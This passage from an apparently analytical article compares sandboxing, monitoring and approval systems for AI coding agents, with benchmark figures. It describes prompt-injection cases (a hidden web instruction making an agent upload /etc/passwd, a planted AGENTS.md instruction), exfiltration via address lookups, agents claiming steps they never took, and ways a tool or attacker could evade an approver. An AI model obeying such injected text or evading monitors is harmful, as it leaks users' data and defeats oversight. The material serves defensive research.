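Six cases are enough to show that the idea can work, but too few to measure how often it does. The oracle also did the hardest part, which was deciding what to allow. In one scenario, a developer asks the agent to publish a project on GitHub, and the two versions differ only in whether a configuration file contains a secret key. The system blocked the leak because the oracle's policy already took the key into account. The test therefore shows that a sandbox for each call can enforce a good policy, but not that anyone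 can reliably write one.

The analysis also stops where a tool starts a shell command, queries a database or calls a web service, and these operations make up much of a coding agent's work. For shell commands, the prototype instead uses a temporary copy of the file system and checks the changes when the command ends.

### An allowlist for each tool call

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose an operating-system layer that would make the judgement about intent as well as enforce it. The proposal also covers agents' identities, inputs and memory. A tool call would pass through four stages:

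1. Fixed rules compare the call with the tool's manifest, a declaration of the access it needs, and with the agent's capability boundary, a signed limit on everything that agent may do.
2. If the case is ambiguous or the stakes are high, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's stated goal. It can also ask a person to confirm.
3. A privileged program works out which files and network destinations the call needs and installs this allowlist in the kernel as eBPF probes. Only then does the tool start, and its child processes inherit the limits.
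4. Afterwards, another component compares the record of the run with the agent's plan. It reports extra or missing steps, including actions the agent claims to have taken but didn't.

Zou and colleagues call their central guarantee "Semantic–Syscall Closure". Under it, a tool and all its descendants can make only the system calls in the set Allow(*t*), where *t* is the tool call. The function SemanticEval computes this set from the call, the agent's capability boundary, the tool's manifest, and labels that record how far the data involved can be trusted.

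Holding a tool to its allowlist is ordinary sandboxing, and the claim is plausible if the probes cover every relevant system call. This would be useful because a malicious tool that passed a check on its arguments still could not open any file outside the list. An allowlist for a single call can also be much narrower than a sandbox that has to suit a whole session.

But the guarantee covers only whether a tool's system calls stay within its allowlist, Allow(*t*), not whether the allowlist expresses what the user wanted. It would hold even if SemanticEval misread every request, or if it permitted every system call for every tool, which would make nobody safer. The user's request isn't one of SemanticEval's four inputs. The request enters through the language model in the second stage, which runs only when the fixed rules escalate a call.

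Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees assume a correct policy, and they ask, "Who writes an agent's capability boundary?" They also acknowledge that AgentKernel must trust the language models that make some of its decisions, although their formal list of trusted components omits these models. They haven't yet measured the system's speed or security under realistic conditions.

AgentKernel permits only the access that the developer, the operator and the current context all allow, so an operator who grants too much still can't exceed the signed boundary. This doesn't help if all three allow access that the user never intended. For example, all three may allow access to a customer database because the agent needs it for its normal work.

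### Functions generated from a declaration

*AgenticOS* describes a design in which the agent has no general system calls. Before starting, the agent submits a manifest that lists its inputs, outputs, permitted web domains and tools, and the actions that need human approval. A builder called Weaver then creates an environment containing only the declared functions. If the manifest doesn't mention the network, the environment has no function for opening a connection.

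The remaining functions have names such as `FetchJSON`, `RunUnitTest` and `SendMessage`. When the agent calls one, a component called the Logic Shutter checks the call against the manifest and labels on the data. A separate gateway then carries out the approved action, using passwords that the agent never receives.

These functions convey more meaning than system calls. A monitor that receives a call to `RunUnitTest` doesn't have to guess which program runs the tests. However, the system must also sandbox the tests when it runs them, because they may contain code the agent wrote. Existing programs such as Git couldn't run unmodified in the agent's environment. AgenticOS is a conceptual design, and the paper reports no experiments.

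It is also unclear who vouches for the manifest. The agent submits it, but the paper's security assumptions require manifests to come from a trusted management system. Both can be true only if someone trustworthy reviews the agent's manifest. Without that review, an attacker who controlled the agent could request the functions the attack needed.

The paper discusses a related problem, "intent drift", in which an agent declares that it will analyse data but its code scans a network. Weaver can reject code that calls undeclared functions, but it can't determine the purpose of arbitrary code, because no program can do that in general. An agent can also do harm using only declared functions, for example by fetching private data, summarising it and uploading the summary. AgenticOS would track labels through such a chain and ask a person to approve the risky step.

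### Matching requests with effects

AgentSight gets evidence of intent from the agent's decrypted conversation with its model. Zheng and colleagues then match this text with kernel events using three clues. The process that triggered the event should descend from the agent, and the event should follow the model's response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. A filename, web address or command from the response may also reappear in the system call. A second language model reads the matched record and explains anything suspicious.

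In one test, an agent had to download and build a software project. The README directed it to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent uploaded `/etc/passwd` as if this were part of the build. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack with high confidence. The other two case studies involved an agent stuck in a loop and a team of agents waiting for one another, so the evaluation includes only one attack. It also includes no count of false alarms. Monitoring slowed three coding workloads by 2.9% on average.

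AgentSight also doesn't block anything. By the time the second model read the record of the attack, the file had already left the machine.

The short time window is also a problem because an agent's action may have effects hours later. AgentLoupe instead gives each new prompt an identifier, which the kernel passes on to the processes, files and connections that the prompt influences. In the staged attack with a scheduled script, AgentLoupe traced the script's later connection back to the exchange with the model that had produced the script. In another test, it linked a session that planted an instruction in an `AGENTS.md` file to a later session that followed the instruction.

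AgentLoupe slowed three workloads by at most 8%. Bao and colleagues didn't measure how often its labels are wrong. They also didn't run AgentSight on their two attacks, so their claim that it would miss both is based on AgentSight's design.

A correct link shows where an action came from, but not whether the user authorised it. If a user had asked for an hourly script that contacts a server, the record would contain the same chain from prompt to script to connection. Only the wording of the conversation would differ, and the second model would have to interpret it.

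### Who vouches for the intent

These five systems rely on quite different sources:

| System | Source of information about purpose | Guarantee if the system works as designed | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawLess | Policies written in advance | The agent stays within the policies | None |
| Brown's tool analysis | An assumed oracle | Each call's effects stay within the oracle's policy | Six cases |
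| AgentKernel | Signed limits, tool manifests and sometimes a language model | A tool stays within its allowlist | None yet |
| AgenticOS | A manifest submitted by the agent | The agent has no undeclared functions | None |
| AgentSight | The agent's conversation, interpreted by a second model | None, because it only observes | Three workloads and three case studies |

An agent's declared intent is only as reliable as the agent was when it declared it. If the agent declares its intent before reading any untrusted content, as CaMeL's planning model does, a prompt injection can't influence the declaration, though the agent may still have misunderstood the user. A coding agent often discovers what it needs only after reading the project, so it would have to revise its declaration just when an injection might have reached it. The rules that ActPlane's agents write for themselves have the same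 weakness.

Another model can judge the intent of an action without having read everything the agent has. Claude Code's automatic permission check, Auto Mode, sends shell commands to a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output. This keeps most injected text away from the classifier. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the classifier still misses 17% of real actions that go too far. A second model may also misread a vague request the same way the agent does. Their agreement would then look like confirmation, although neither had any further information about what the user meant.

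The user can settle that question, but only if the prompt puts it in terms they can judge. A request to approve writes to `app.db` doesn't show which records will be lost. Frequent prompts are also a problem, because people who almost always click "yes" may stop reading them. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though most of those actions may have been fine.

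Policies written in advance avoid the interruptions, but whoever writes them has to anticipate the task. AgenticOS would record who approved each risky action, so that an identifiable person is responsible for a payment or a change to a live system. That record is useful after an accident, but it doesn't establish that the person understood what they were approving.

### Running the command before judging it

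CAPER, Wu and colleagues' system, postpones the judgement until there is evidence of what a command does. In their example, a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which follows instructions in a file called a Makefile. Those instructions delete only the build folder in one project, but delete the source code and its history in another. An approver that reads only the request and the command can't tell which will be deleted.

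For each shell command, CAPER does the following:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records the system calls, and holds back the output.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output, and reads of files that contain passwords. For small text files, the report includes the changes themselves.
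4. A language model receives the user's task, the earlier conversation, the command and the report, and decides whether the effects fit the task.
5. If it approves, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The report is needed because the raw record is too long. In one benchmark, the record's median size was 62.5 kilobytes per command, compared with 0.9 kilobytes for the report. CAPER runs an approved command only once and keeps the files from that run, so nothing can change between the check and the real action as long as all the effects are inside the container.

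Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking development request can lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these tasks has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table includes Auto Mode and YoloFS, the existing systems that each did best on one of the benchmarks. YoloFS shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it undo them.

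| System | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code Auto Mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | Not applicable |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

In the table, Auto Mode ran inside Claude Code, while CAPER ran in a simpler harness. For a fairer comparison, Wu and colleagues also ran CAPER inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier. In that setup, 10.0% of SABER tasks and 6.9% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm, still well below Auto Mode's figures.

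On SABER, the agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks with CAPER, compared with 57.4% without any approval, because it declined or paused more often. Time and money were less of a problem. The approver took about 3.2 seconds per command, roughly the same as without the report, and the sandbox added about half a second to each approved command.

### What the evidence replaces

Wu and colleagues also varied the information that the approver received on YoloFS-Ext. Given the full conversation but no report, the approver allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the command's effects instead of observing them, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver blocked the same share of safe twins. It approved nearly all the harmless tools only when it received observed effects.

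The approver did even better when it saw only the command and the report, without the user's request or the conversation. It allowed harm in 1.0% of the dangerous tasks and blocked none of the twins. This suggests that YoloFS-Ext hardly tests judgements about purpose. Its harmful tools replace source code with a stub or delete files, and an approver can recognise that as damage without knowing the task. The benchmark results are good evidence that CAPER finds hidden effects. SABER depends more on what the user asked for, and CAPER still let 6.7% of its tasks end in harm.

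Evidence doesn't make up for a weak approver either. When a weaker model was the approver, the report reduced blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Without the report, the weaker model had apparently avoided some harm by blocking commands more or less indiscriminately.

None of the tests included an attacker who knew about CAPER. Such an attacker could write a tool that behaves well when it detects the sandbox, or one that waits until later to do harm. They could also spread a harmful change over several commands that each look innocent. Text from a malicious file can reach the approver through the conversation or the report. CAPER tells the approver to treat both as evidence, not instructions, but a model may not comply.

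### Effects that a rollback can't undo

CAPER can restore a file because its snapshot contains the old version, but the snapshot doesn't cover other computers. If a command sends an email or deletes a record on a remote server, the change happens before the approver reads the report, and restoring the container doesn't undo it. YoloFS did worse on SABER than having no approval at all, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the fact that nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it.

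This is why CAPER switches the network off. The report still shows an attempted connection, its destination, and the files that the same process had already read, so the approver can block an attempted leak. But connections that the user wanted also fail. In the bug-fix example, CAPER's sandbox would have stopped the status report along with the password.

Wu and colleagues suggest allowing connections to sites such as package registries, because a rollback deletes whatever the agent downloads into the container. But a rollback can't undo the request itself, which can carry data out, just as address lookups carried secret keys in the attack on Claude Code. Wu and colleagues also suggest a proxy that records each request and returns a made-up answer. This keeps the request from leaving, but a program that needs the real answer, such as a ticket number, can't finish its work.

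An agent can reverse some remote actions with a second action, such as restoring a deleted record from a backup. Restoring the record requires the service to have kept a copy, and it can't reverse what other people did in the meantime, such as cancelling an order because the customer's account was missing. Adam and colleagues propose grouping all the tool calls from one prompt into a transaction that either takes effect completely or not at all. This would work for remote services only if they supported it.

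### One request through two systems

Suppose a shop keeps its customer accounts in a local database file, `app.db`. The owner asks an agent to "clean up old records", meaning accounts that customers have closed. The agent takes "old" to mean not updated for a year, and writes a script to delete those accounts. Some belong to customers who still pay for a monthly subscription.

In AgentKernel, the fixed rules would allow the script, because its manifest lists `app.db` and the agent has permission to change that file. If the rules passed the case to the language model, the model would compare "delete accounts not updated for a year" with "clean up old records" and probably find that they match. The kernel would then confine the script to the database, which would stop it from uploading the customer list but not from deleting accounts, because every deletion would be a permitted write to `app.db`.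 The final comparison with the agent's plan would find no discrepancy, because the plan contains the same mistake.

CAPER would run the script on the real file and keep the snapshot in case the change had to be undone. Its report might show that `app.db` had shrunk and that the script had printed "4,120 records deleted". The database isn't a text file, so the report wouldn't list the deleted accounts. In one of Wu and colleagues' case studies, the user asked for a database migration, which also deleted three tables. The approver saw that the database had shrunk and blocked the action because a migration shouldn't lose data. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script. But a cleanup is supposed to make the database smaller, so the approver would probably allow it, and CAPER would discard the snapshot.

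Both systems would be much better at catching a script that also tried to delete the shop's invoices from another folder. AgentKernel's allowlist would block the deletion, and CAPER's report would list the missing files. Neither system would catch the misreading of "old" because its effects match the words of the request.

To catch the mistake, someone would have to compare the deleted accounts with the list of subscriptions. The agent could do this before deleting anything and ask the owner, "Delete 4,120 accounts, including 312 with active subscriptions?" The owner could answer immediately. But the agent would first have to recognise that subscriptions matter, and an agent that did might not have misread the request. A simpler precaution is to keep the snapshot for a few weeks, since the first customer to complain will probably reveal the mistake.
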